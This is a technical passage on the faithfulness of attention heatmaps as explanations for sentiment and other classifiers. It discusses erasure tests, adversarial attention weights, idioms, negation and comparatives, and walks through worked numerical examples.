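Jain and Wallace argued in an early version of their paper that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction. They left that sentence out of the published version, which seems right. If the hidden state at "was" carries information from "waste", a heatmap that highlights either word can reflect the influence of "waste".

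Wiegreffe and Pinter had more basic objections. The search treats the weights as free numbers, but in the real network they are computed by a component trained with the rest of the network, and that component might never produce the alternative weights. The search also starts afresh for each text. For an average IMDB review, it can adjust 179 weights and has to preserve only one output number, so its success is not surprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also saw no contradiction in a prediction having several explanations. Jain and Wallace themselves concede that the attention component may be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

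The search is therefore good evidence against the claim that the model called this review negative because it attended to "waste", though it is only weak evidence that the word was irrelevant.

### Removing hidden states until the verdict changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an erasure test on the hidden states. They set the attention weight at one position to zero, scaled up the other weights so that they summed to 1 again, and ran the output layer. Without the scaling, the weighted sum would shrink toward zero, and the output might change just because the network had never been trained on such small sums.

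They deliberately chose a lenient test, which checked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, regardless of which words went into them. Their classifiers predicted one of five or ten classes on three sets of reviews (IMDB, Yelp and Amazon) and one set of questions sorted by topic. Some classifiers applied attention to all the words at once. Others used the two-level design of Yang and colleagues, and in those they tested only the upper level, where attention weights whole sentences.

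The first test compared the effect of removing the item with the largest attention weight to that of removing one picked at random. In the two-level recurrent networks, removing the top item usually moved the output further, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were close anyway. This is encouraging for heatmaps, but often neither removal had much effect, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In 84 to 90 per cent of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. In roughly 8 to 12 per cent, removing the top item changed the class but removing the random one did not, and in about 1 to 3 per cent the reverse happened. These networks typically spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer, so one might have expected the top sentence to matter more.

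Next they removed items one after another, starting with the largest weight, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should get there quickly. They compared it with three others:

- a random order;
- the order of the gradients with respect to the attention weights, meaning how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each weight;
- the order of the gradient multiplied by the weight.

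With a single output score, the score's gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $w^\top h_t$, the factor from the three-word example at the start that the heatmap leaves out. Multiplying this gradient by the attention weight $\alpha_t$ gives the position's contribution to the score.

The attention order often took fewer removals than the random order, but the gradient order usually took fewer than attention. In ten of the 16 models with context, the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it took fewer for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

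The recurrent classifiers with word-level attention often worked on hundreds of tokens, and they had to lose a very large share of them before the prediction changed. For several combinations of model, dataset and ranking, the median share was at or near 100 per cent. A few dark words can hardly be the reason for a prediction that stays the same without them and without most of the rest of the text. The network with nearly equal states in the "waste of time" example would behave this way, since any one of its four hidden states still gives a probability of about 0.01 when the other three are removed.

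Serrano and Smith checked this explanation by changing how much context each hidden state could hold. When it could draw only on nearby words, predictions changed after far fewer words were removed. With no context, even fewer removals were needed, and ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. On Amazon reviews with no context, even the worst of the four rankings had to remove more than half of the words in only 12.4 per cent of texts. The models with clearer maps were less accurate, however: on Yelp, accuracy fell from 62.3 per cent with a recurrent unit to 58.2 per cent without context.

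Many highlighted words may have to be removed before the prediction changes, even when the heatmap is accurate. A review that complains in ten different sentences should stay negative after losing three of them, and no short list of words is the right explanation for that prediction. The test is fairest when it compares different rankings of the words in the same text, because the repetition is the same for all of them. Even then, nobody knows the smallest set of words whose removal would change the prediction, because checking every subset would take far too long. Serrano and Smith also had to leave out texts whose predicted class never changed, even when they replaced everything with a vector of zeros.

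Han and colleagues also run the test in reverse, deleting the words ranked least relevant first. If the ranking is good, the prediction should stay the same until many words have been deleted.

### Deleting a word and zeroing its weight

Leave-one-out deletes a word from the text, while Serrano and Smith's test keeps the word but excludes the hidden state at its position. The two tests can give opposite results.

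In another invented example, the text is "not good". The hidden state at "good" is negative because the recurrent unit has already processed "not".

| | Weight on "not" | Weight on "good" | $w^\top h$ at "not" | $w^\top h$ at "good" | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.20 |
| Zero the weight on "not" | 0 | 1 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Delete "not" from the text | none | 1 | none | +3.0 | 0.95 |

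The word "not" made the prediction slightly less negative according to the zeroed-weight test, but was the only reason for the negative prediction according to the deletion test. Both results are correct because the tests remove different things. Zeroing the attention weight removes what the attention step collects at that position, but leaves what the word has already passed on to other positions. Deleting the word removes all of its influence and makes the network recompute every hidden state and attention weight.

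Zeroing a word's attention weight can also change the prediction when deleting the word does not. If a network stores the sentiment of a phrase at a neighbouring "but", zeroing the weight there may change the prediction, whereas deleting "but" from the text lets the network store that sentiment elsewhere.

Removing a word can change a transformer's prediction because the word's content is missing or because the other words now receive different attention. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* separates these effects by erasing a word's vector in two ways. With fixed routing, the attention weights stay as they were for the original text, so any change in the prediction comes mainly from the lost content. With dynamic routing, the model computes new weights, so the change also includes the effect of redirected attention.

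The right intervention depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model relied on the word "dreadful", the test should delete or replace that word. Zeroing the attention weight is the right test for a claim about a hidden state, such as that the attention step took most of its information from this position. Most people who show a heatmap are making a claim about words, even though the weights it displays apply to hidden states.

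### What the reply in 2019 changed

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's work on correlations convincing, but objected to the conclusions drawn from shuffled and alternative weights. They proposed four tests that take the rest of the network into account.

They first checked whether the model needed attention at all by training the same recurrent network again with all its attention weights fixed at the same value. The F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST. On two news datasets the scores differed so little that they dropped those datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They called SST borderline but kept it.

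This weakens the shuffling result as evidence about attention in general. If a network does nearly as well with equal weights, it is not surprising that other weights also give the right answer. For someone reading a heatmap of that SST model, though, this is if anything a reason to disregard the heatmap.

They next trained the network eight times from different random starts to measure how much the weights vary between ordinary runs. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. For one class of the diabetes data they varied a lot, so it is less impressive there when a search finds very different weights. This variation is a useful baseline, because a distance of 0.4 between two maps means little until one knows how far apart two ordinary training runs end up.

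For the test with frozen weights, they took the attention weights from the trained recurrent network and forced them on a simpler model that processes each word without context. If the weights really pick out useful words, the simpler model should benefit. Its F1 scores were:

| Weights in the simpler model | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.817 | 0.888 |
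| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversarial network | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights helped most, although on SST the gain over equal weights was only 0.012. The weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. This does not show that they explain the recurrent network's own predictions, since weights that help one model may poorly describe how another works.

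The adversarial network in the last row comes from their most demanding test. Instead of adjusting the weights for one text at a time, they trained a complete second network to imitate the predictions of the original while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new network and $b$ the original. TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards the difference in attention.

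On IMDB, one such network had an average attention distance of 0.405 from the original, out of a maximum of 0.69, but its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average and its F1 score was 0.906. A larger $\lambda$ raised the distance to 0.615, with predictions differing by 0.022 and an F1 score of 0.905. On SST, the attention distance was 0.514 and predictions differed by 0.036. Even a network trained only to copy the predictions, with no reward for different attention, differed by 0.032 on SST, so changing the attention added only about 0.004.

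A working classifier can make nearly the same predictions with very different heatmaps, which is a stronger version of Jain and Wallace's finding. Changing the heatmaps this much is not quite as easy as their original search suggested, because that search treated each text separately and found more distant weights for the same change in output. In one IMDB example, "brilliant and moving performances by Tom and Peter Finch", the text-by-text search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained network gave several words weights above 0.1.

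The adversarial weights then did worse in the simpler model than equal weights did. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as a sign that ordinary training gives attention something useful that the adversarial network lacks. They concluded that heatmaps can be plausible explanations, but that whether they are faithful needs to be tested in each case.

On SST and IMDB, attention weights still agree only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and very different attention maps can still give nearly the same predictions. The broader claim in Jain and Wallace's title, that attention is not explanation, does not follow from the experiments. An alternative map doesn't make the original one false, and the results with frozen weights are hard to reconcile with the idea that attention is meaningless. But none of the four tests shows that the darkest word in a particular review was the reason for its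 label.

### Tests on language models in 2026

Deleting words nearly always makes a prediction worse, so a drop in probability proves little by itself. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) therefore compare each map with random sets of tokens. They keep the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores, delete the rest and measure how much of the prediction is left, on a scale where 0 is the output for an empty text and 1 is the output for the full text. They then do the same with 50 random sets of equal size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the map beats, so 50 is no better than chance.

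They tested seven open language models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. With deletion, the win rates of attention on SST-2 (the two-label version of SST) and IMDB were:

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 44.0 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 | 94.9 |
| Mistral | 57.5 | 83.8 |
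| DeepSeek | 62.2 | 84.6 |

The faithfulness of attention varies between models. On IMDB, attention nearly always identifies influential words better than chance in Qwen, but does slightly worse than chance in GPT-2.

The result also depends on what happens to the other tokens. Deleting them leaves unnatural text, so Basu and Chakraborty also tried filling the gaps with tokens from other examples. In their worked example, the map of "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". When those two words stand alone, 79 per cent of the prediction remains and the win rate is 92. With filler words such as "a" and "an" in the gaps, the figures drop to 39 per cent and 68. On IMDB, filling the gaps more often helped; for example, Llama 3.2's win rate rose from 71.3 to 91.8. They count a win rate above 55 as positive evidence, and in 5 of 28 comparisons attention passed that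 threshold with one method but not the other. It seems sensible to use both methods and to trust the result more when they agree.

Averaged over their short sentiment texts, gradients did worse than attention and often ranked a function word at the start of the sentence highest. If attention disagrees with gradients in models like these, the gradients may well be wrong. This doesn't overturn the 2019 correlations, which came from recurrent networks and also held for leave-one-out scores, but it is a good reason not to use gradients as the only check.

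A deletion score should also be compared with the highest score possible. Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026), in *Reading Why*, built a small transformer that decides whether one sentence follows from another, with its own measure of each word's importance. Deleting the top word by that measure changed the answer in 44 per cent of sentence pairs, while only 53 per cent had any deletion that could change it. The measure explained the model's answers better than the attention weights did.

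The result of such a test on one open model may not hold for other models, and an open model's heatmap may not explain a closed model's predictions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared language models and found that their attention patterns were very similar, with squared correlations of 0.747 to 0.984 for average attention. The effects of removing parts of the input were much less similar. Two models can therefore have matching heatmaps and still depend on different words.

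A model that passes this test on one kind of input may not pass it on another. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) examined a detector of fake voice recordings that uses attention to weight 13 layers of a speech model. Won removed the layers from the attention step one at a time and checked whether the error rate rose most for those with the largest weights. The rank correlation between weight and rise in error was 0.62 for replayed recordings of real voices. For synthetic speech it was −0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 13 layers.

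The average attention weights barely changed when Won resampled the recordings, so the heatmap would have given no warning. The explanation is probably how the detector used the attention step's output. Removing that output raised the error rate on replayed recordings from 2.00 to 2.76 per cent, but lowered it on synthetic speech from 2.19 to 1.52 per cent. For synthetic speech, then, the heatmap showed a part of the network that made the detector less accurate. Won adds that neighbouring layers hold overlapping information, so removing them one at a time may have missed a real connection for synthetic speech.

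The weights in that study belong to layers of a speech model, not words, but sentiment classifiers could have the same problem. A map might pass the test on plainly worded reviews but fail on reviews full of idioms or comparisons, and an average over the whole test set would hide that failure. Anyone who wants to interpret maps of such sentences should test those maps separately.

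## Idioms

The sentiment of a phrase usually follows from its parts. For example, "a tasty dessert" is positive because "tasty" is positive. But in "the dessert was to die for", the praise comes from the whole phrase "to die for". Linguists call a meaning non-compositional if it does not follow from the meanings of the separate words, and sentiment can be non-compositional too. An attention heatmap gives each word one colour, so it cannot show that three words express praise only as a group.

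Some idioms cause no trouble. "Rotten apple" is negative whether it refers to a fruit or a person, as Dankers and Lucas (2023) point out in *Non-Compositionality in Sentiment*, so a classifier that takes the words literally still gets the right label. Some phrases that do cause trouble are not really idioms. The paper's examples include "terribly fascinating", whose two words have opposite sentiment, and "yeah right", which expresses scorn though neither word does on its own.

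Dankers and Lucas also measured how far a phrase's sentiment departs from what its parts suggest. They had people rate 259 phrases from SST, each made of two shorter phrases, on a scale from 0 to 6. To find a phrase's expected rating, they replaced one half with three others of the same grammatical type and similar sentiment, and averaged the ratings of the results. "A nearly terminal case of the cutes" got 5.33, while its altered versions averaged only about 1.2. Only 67 of the 259 phrases were more than one point away from their expected rating, and figurative language was over-represented among them. Each half had to be at least three tokens long, so the study doesn't directly measure short idioms such as "on point".

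### Two documented errors

Two papers on aspect classifiers list idioms among their models' errors. Tang and colleagues report that their memory network got "dessert was also to die for!" wrong for the aspect "dessert". Huang, Ou and Carley report in *Aspect Level Sentiment Classification with Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks* (2018) that their model failed on "the service was on point" for the aspect "service".

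Both are prediction errors, and neither paper prints a heatmap for its idiom or reports which wrong label the model chose. Tang and colleagues' network may have given "die" a large weight and predicted negative, but it may just as well have predicted neutral. The five heatmaps that Huang and colleagues print show successes. For "boot time", the model picks out "super fast". These maps don't show what a heatmap looks like when the model gets an idiom wrong.

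The model of Huang and colleagues has two recurrent networks, one for the sentence and one for the aspect, and each runs in both directions. They produce a hidden state $h_i$ for every word of the sentence and a state $a_j$ for every word of the aspect. The model then compares each sentence word with each aspect word and combines the results:

$$I_{ij} = h_i^\top a_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(I_{ij})}{\sum_i \exp(I_{ij})}, \qquad \beta_{ij} = \frac{\exp(I_{ij})}{\sum_j \exp(I_{ij})}, \qquad \gamma_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\bar\beta_j$$

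Here $\bar\beta_j$ is the average of $\beta_{ij}$ over the sentence, and it sets how much each aspect word counts. The $\gamma_i$ are the attention weights shown in the heatmaps, and the output layer receives $\sum_i \gamma_i h_i$. If the aspect is a single word like "service", $\bar\beta$ is 1 and the weights are an ordinary softmax over the dot products of the hidden states with the aspect's state. On the restaurant reviews, the model averaged 79.7 per cent accuracy over ten training runs.

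It also failed on "it took about 2 1/2 hours to be served our 2 courses", where the aspect is "served". The sentence contains no opinion word, so even a model that classified it correctly would have no obvious word to highlight.

### What colour on "for" means

Tang and colleagues say that their network cannot handle "to die for" because it treats single words as the basic unit. With one hop, and leaving aside the aspect's own contribution, the output layer's score for positive sentiment is a weighted average of one number per word, $w^\top m_i$, so it can't be higher than the highest of those numbers. As an invented example, suppose "die" has the value −3, "was", "to" and "for" have 0, "also" has 0.2 and the exclamation mark has 0.3. The score is then at most 0.3 whatever the weights are, and it reaches 0.3 only if the exclamation mark gets all the weight and the idiom gets none.

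Training could make the value of "for" strongly positive, but the network uses the same vector for "for" in "we waited for an hour", so that complaint would become more positive too. The attention weights in the first hop can't capture the idiom either. They depend on each word's own vector and the aspect (plus, in one version, the word's distance from the aspect), so being next to "for" doesn't affect the weight of "die". Later hops can adjust the weights to the mixture of words collected so far, but they still add up single-word vectors, so the network never has a vector for the phrase.

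In a recurrent classifier, the hidden state at one word may hold the meaning of a whole idiom. When the forward unit reaches "for" in "to die for", it has already processed "to die", so $w^\top h_t$ may be strongly positive at "for" even if it is negative at "die". The same is possible in a transformer.

The same colour on "for" can therefore be a fault in one model and correct in another. In Tang and colleagues' network, it would mean much of the weight went to a preposition. In a recurrent classifier or a transformer, it may mean the attention step collected the idiom from the position where it was complete, although a hidden state that could hold the phrase does not necessarily do so. Huang and colleagues' recurrent model still failed on "on point". They attribute this to uncommon idioms, which is plausible because the training set is small, but they did not test this explanation.

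### Checking a suspected idiom

To find out what a classifier does with an idiom, one can run it on a few altered versions of the sentence:

- the sentence without the whole idiom;
- the sentence without each part of the idiom in turn;
- the sentence with a literal paraphrase in place of the idiom.

As with shuffled weights, the output layer's scores are a better measure of change than the probabilities.

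The table gives invented scores for three classifiers. A positive score means the classifier predicts positive sentiment. To keep the calculation short, "to die" counts as one part, so the idiom has two parts.

| Text | Stores the phrase as a unit | Adds up single words | Ignores the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| dessert was also to die for! | +2.6 | −1.5 | +0.9 |
| dessert was also to die! | −1.7 | −1.6 | +0.8 |
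| dessert was also for! | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| dessert was also! | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| dessert was also delicious! | +2.9 | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| **Effect of the whole idiom** | +2.4 | −1.8 | +0.1 |
| **Interaction** | +4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The effect of the whole idiom is the score of the full sentence minus the score without the idiom. The interaction is the part of this effect that the separate effects of "to die" and "for" don't account for. If $f$ is the score, $A$ is "to die" and $B$ is "for", then

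$$\text{interaction} = f(\text{full}) - f(\text{without } A) - f(\text{without } B) + f(\text{without both})$$

For the classifier that stores the phrase as a unit, this is $2.6 - 0.3 - (-1.7) + 0.2 = 4.2$. "To die" alone lowers the score and "for" alone barely changes it, but together they raise it a lot.

The classifier that adds up single words gets the sentence wrong because, with zero interaction, it adds the negative effect of "die" to the total unchanged. It scores "delicious" correctly, so the rest of the sentence doesn't cause the error. The flaw in the classifier that ignores the phrase is easier to miss because its prediction is correct. It would call the dessert good even without the idiom, so a heatmap with "die for" in dark colours would be misleading.

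In the classifier with the large interaction, removing "for" lowers the score by 4.3 and removing "to die" lowers it by 2.3. These leave-one-out scores add up to 6.6, but removing the whole idiom lowers the score by only 2.4. The difference is the interaction, which both leave-one-out scores include because each deletion breaks the idiom. "For" gets the higher leave-one-out score because deleting it leaves "to die" behind. That score correctly measures the effect of deleting "for", but it's easy to misread as evidence that the model treats prepositions as positive.

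Deletion leaves strange sentences such as "dessert was also for!", so one should repeat the test with filler words in the gaps. Computing the interaction for an ordinary pair of neighbours such as "was also" gives a useful baseline, since most neighbouring words interact a little.

Another useful control is a sentence that uses the same words literally, such as "soldiers ready to die for their country", because a model that has learned an idiom too well may treat literal uses as figurative. *IdiomX A Multilingual Benchmark for Idiom Understanding, Retrieval, and Interpretation* (2026) tested RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, on telling figurative from literal uses. RoBERTa achieved an AUC of 0.979 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but sometimes labelled frequent idioms as figurative in literal contexts. In two of the printed errors, its confidence was above 0.999. The task was idiom detection,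 but a sentiment classifier could make the same mistake.

None of these tests shows where the model stored the idiom. To find out whether the hidden state at "for" contributed the idiom to the final sum, one has to leave the text unchanged and set the attention weight there to zero, as Serrano and Smith did.

### Scoring phrases in recurrent networks

Researchers have developed methods that compute phrase scores and interactions systematically. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition for the LSTM, a recurrent unit with gates like those of the gated recurrent unit. It splits every hidden state into two vectors:

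$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the contribution of a chosen phrase alone, and $\gamma_t$ is everything that involves other words. (These symbols are unrelated to the attention weights of Huang and colleagues.) Applying the output layer's weights to the final $\beta$ gives the phrase's score.

The difficulty is that an LSTM multiplies quantities that both depend on the phrase and on its context. If a gate is $p_1 + r_1$ and the content it multiplies is $p_2 + r_2$, where $p$ comes from the phrase and $r$ from the rest, their product is

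$$p_1 p_2 + p_1 r_2 + r_1 p_2 + r_1 r_2$$

Contextual decomposition credits the phrase with $p_1 p_2$ and puts the other three terms into $\gamma$. First it has to write the gates as sums, although they are curved functions of their inputs. It does this by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging the change that each one makes. For two inputs, the share of $y_1$ is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

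If both inputs are 1, each gets 0.482, and the two shares add up to $\tanh(2) = 0.964$.

Murdoch and colleagues tried contextual decomposition on LSTMs trained on SST and Yelp. One example is "used to be my favorite", which is negative although "favorite" is a strongly positive word. Gradients, leave-one-out and two other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, which is much closer to how a person would explain the phrase.

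They also looked for SST reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the review, and measured how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradients 0.61 and leave-one-out 0.58. Its advantage was less consistent for single words. Its word scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the word weights of a simple linear classifier on SST, the highest of five methods, but only 0.52 on Yelp, where an older method reached 0.56.

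The method calculates an interaction by subtracting the scores of a phrase's parts from the score of the whole phrase. The tests of these interactions covered negated phrases but not idioms. The LSTMs used have no attention step and predict from the last hidden state. The method is therefore an alternative to an attention heatmap, and it would have to be extended to attention's weighted sum before it could be used to check a heatmap.

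Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, apply the same subtraction to the vectors themselves and divide the length of the difference by the length of the phrase's vector. In their example, the idiom "piece of cake", meaning an easy task, should have a larger interaction than "slice of cake", which makes sense word by word. Saphra and Lopez measured how interactions vary with grammar but left idioms to future work. They also warn that the split is only approximate, because changing the context can change the part that is supposed to come from the phrase alone.

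### Interactions in transformers

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, tested multiword expressions, a category that includes idioms. They replaced pairs of words with padding tokens in BERT and GPT-2 and computed an interaction from the same four cases as in the dessert example. In BERT, words within a multiword expression interacted more strongly than other pairs at the same distance, and this held across distances. In GPT-2, it held only when the two words were further apart and further from the word being predicted. The results support the idea that transformers process such phrases partly as units, but they don't show how this affects sentiment predictions, because both models were filling in or continuing text.

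Checking one suspected idiom takes only a handful of model runs. Finding every important interaction in a text is much harder, because a text of $n$ words has $2^n$ versions with some words masked. For 20 words that is already more than a million. SPEX, the method that Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) present in *SPEX*, makes the search manageable by assuming that only a few combinations of words matter. It writes the model's output as

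$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle} F(k)$$

where $m$ lists which words are masked, $k$ stands for a combination of words, $\langle m,k\rangle$ counts how many words of the combination are masked, and $F(k)$ is the strength of the combination. With only two parts to mask, $F$ for the pair is exactly the interaction defined above divided by four, so the invented dessert classifier would have $4.2/4 = 1.05$.

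SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy lines. It can then identify the few combinations with large values from the pattern of outputs, without testing each combination separately. With the paper's settings, a 64-word text takes about 23,000 model runs (taking the logarithm in the paper's formula to base 2), which is far fewer than the $2^{64}$ possible masks but many more runs than a heatmap needs.

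The running example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which makes little sense to a reader. SPEX identifies the two words as positive together. Masking only "never" changes the model's prediction to negative.

For sentiment, Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on reviews from IMDB and SST. They checked how well each method's scores predicted the model's output for 10,000 new random masks per text. On short reviews, SPEX did about as well as the best methods that enumerate all interactions. On long reviews, where enumeration is impractical, it predicted the output better than methods that score single words. This is good evidence that interactions matter to sentiment models in general, but Kang and colleagues did not test idioms separately. They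 also concede that SPEX can fail when many combinations matter at once and that people find long lists of interactions slow to read.

### Idioms in pretrained models

A large pretraining corpus is likely to contain "to die for" many more times than a few thousand restaurant sentences. Dankers and Lucas tested eight pretrained encoders on their 259 phrases after training them on the rest of SST. The large version of RoBERTa had an F1 score of 0.47 on all the phrases and 0.37 on the 67 least compositional. The scores are low partly because there are seven classes, and the same model also got 0.47 on the ordinary SST test set, so the drop of 0.10 is more informative than the scores themselves. The best models on the 67 phrases reached 0.43, and one of them had also been trained on IMDB reviews.

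RoBERTa's agreement with human ratings varied a lot from phrase to phrase. People rated "a nearly terminal case of the cutes" 5.33, but RoBERTa's score was 2.00, as if the phrase described a literal illness. For "all the excitement of eating oatmeal", the model's score of 2.33 was close to the human rating of 2.00. These encoders date from 2019 to 2023, and the results may not carry over to today's large generative models.

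In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) tested 1,482 English idioms on transformers that translate into seven European languages. When a model paraphrased an idiom, the idiom's words had given more attention to one another and less to the surrounding text than the words of literally used phrases had. Attention therefore seems to help bind the phrase together. But the models translated at least 76 per cent of the figurative uses word for word, so a transformer that could store an idiom as a unit may not have done so.

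*Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) reports that in language models, idioms take on their figurative meaning in the early layers and some attention heads are active across many different idioms. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) tested heads by switching them off one at a time at the idiom's tokens. Removing certain heads made the figurative interpretation less probable and the literal one more probable, which is causal evidence that those heads matter. If a sentiment model also forms figurative meaning in its early layers, a heatmap of its last layer will not show that process.

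Scores for single words may not reveal an idiom even when the model has recognised it. Jang, Yu and Frassinelli (2023), in *Figurative Language Processing*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet to tell sarcasm, similes, idioms and metaphors apart, with F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.95. They used SHAP, a method that estimates each word's contribution by adding and removing words, to list the 20 most important words for each class. Positive emotion words dominated the sarcasm lists, and words like "resembled" and "like" topped the simile lists for BERT and XLNet. The idiom lists showed no clear pattern, which is partly to be expected, since different idioms use different words and a list of 20 can't cover them.

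### Attention on the idiom itself

In *G-IdiomAlign*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide a rare direct comparison of how much attention a model pays to an idiom and whether it gets the idiom right, although their task is not sentiment. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open language model, an idiom in one language and asked for one with the same meaning in another. In half of the tests, the prompt also explained the idiom in English.

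They define the idiom attention ratio as the total attention on the idiom's tokens while the model writes its answer:

$$\text{IAR} = \sum_{k \in \text{idiom}} \bar A(k)$$

$\bar A(k)$ is the attention weight on token $k$, averaged over all layers, heads and positions in the answer. After unusable outputs were discarded, 189 answers remained for each type of prompt.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Median ratio, correct | Median ratio, wrong |
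|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idiom only | 53 | 136 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Idiom and explanation | 123 | 66 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Median attention on the explanation did differ slightly, at 0.07 for correct answers and 0.06 for wrong ones. Ye and colleagues treat all of these figures as correlations, not as evidence of what caused an answer.

This result is a reason not to judge a model's grasp of an idiom by how dark the idiom is in a heatmap, but it comes from one model and a different task. Averaging over all heads may also hide a real difference. Adding the explanation to the prompt changed which heads attended most to the idiom or its explanation much more than it changed which layers did. If idioms depend on a few heads, as the experiments with switched-off heads suggest, the average could stay at 0.06 whether or not those heads processed the idiom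 correctly.

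## Comparatives, negation and contrast words

Comparatives, negators and contrast words often have little sentiment of their own, but they change what other words contribute. "Better" is favourable to one side of a comparison and unfavourable to the other. "Never" reverses the sentiment of the words it applies to, so "never disappointing" is praise. "Too" can turn praise into complaint, since a sweet dessert may be good but one that is too sweet isn't. "But" usually gives more weight to what follows it, so "slow but charming" is more positive than "charming but slow".

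To understand a comparative or negated sentence, a reader must know which words the comparative or negator acts on and in which direction. A heatmap can't show either because it gives each word only one shade.

### Three reviews that two classifiers got wrong

Tang and colleagues list "i 've had better japanese food at a mall food court" among the errors made by the version of their memory network that uses word distance. Most readers would expect "better" to be dark in a heatmap, and the word does matter, because without it the sentence only reports where someone once ate. But "better" is praise for food from somewhere else, and the sentence never mentions the restaurant under review. A reader has to infer that this restaurant lost the comparison, and it helps to know that a mall food court is a low standard. "Better" is also the obvious word to highlight in "I've never had better Japanese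 food", which is high praise, so highlighting it is consistent with either a positive or a negative verdict.

Using word distance may even do harm here. If the aspect is "japanese food", "better" is right next to it, so the network multiplies the vector for "better" by 10/11, the largest factor any word in the sentence can have.

The same list of errors includes "dinner here is never disappointing". A reader would look for colour on "never" and "disappointing", but if both words were dark, the network could have combined them correctly or counted each as negative. If only "disappointing" were dark, the network might have failed to use "never". In a recurrent classifier, though, the hidden state at "disappointing" might already include the reversal from "never".

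The recurrent network of Huang and colleagues failed on "i have never had a bad meal (or bad service) @ pigalle". It handled "definitely not edible", where the negator comes directly before the word it reverses. In the Pigalle review, "never" has to reverse two uses of "bad", three and seven tokens later if the bracket counts as a token. Huang and colleagues call this a complex expression and suggest adding grammatical structure to the model. Neither paper prints a heatmap for these errors, so we can't tell which words would have been dark.

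### What a network without word order cannot tell apart

For some comparisons, it is possible to prove that a network must fail. Take the version of Tang and colleagues' network that does not use distance, and two sentences with "pizza" as the aspect:

- the pizza is better than the pasta
- the pasta is better than the pizza

Apart from the aspect, both sentences consist of "the", "the", "is", "better", "than" and "pasta", in a different order, so the network's memory holds the same vectors. In hop 1, the score of each word depends only on its own vector and the aspect vector $u_0$, so "better" gets the same score in both sentences, and so does every other word. The softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials, which does not depend on their order either. The attention weights are therefore the same, and so is the weighted sum. If $\pi$ is any reordering of the words,

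$$\sum_i \alpha_{\pi(i)}\, m_{\pi(i)} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, m_i$$

Hop 1 thus outputs the same vector $u_1$ for both sentences. Hop 2 receives the same $u_1$ and the same words, so its output is also the same, and this continues up to the output layer. The network therefore predicts the same sentiment toward the pizza for both sentences, and every word has the same weight in both maps. The correct answers are opposite, so at most one prediction is right. More training data, better word vectors or extra hops cannot change this.

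Distance does separate these two sentences. With $n = 7$, the distance factor $1 - l_i/n$ from the earlier example comes to:

| Word | Factor in "the pizza is better than the pasta" | Factor in "the pasta is better than the pizza" |
|---|---|---|
| first "the" | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| is | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| better | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| than | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| second "the" | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| pasta | 0.29 | 0.29 |

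In the first sentence "pizza" is closer to "better" than to "than", and in the second it is closer to "than". A network could exploit this difference by treating "than" as a negative word. Suppose the output layer gives "better" a value of +7, "than" −7 and everything else 0, and all six attention weights are equal. The scores are then $(5 - 4)/6 \approx +0.17$ and $(4 - 5)/6 \approx -0.17$, so the network classifies both sentences correctly. But it would also count "than" against the portions in "the portions were more than generous".

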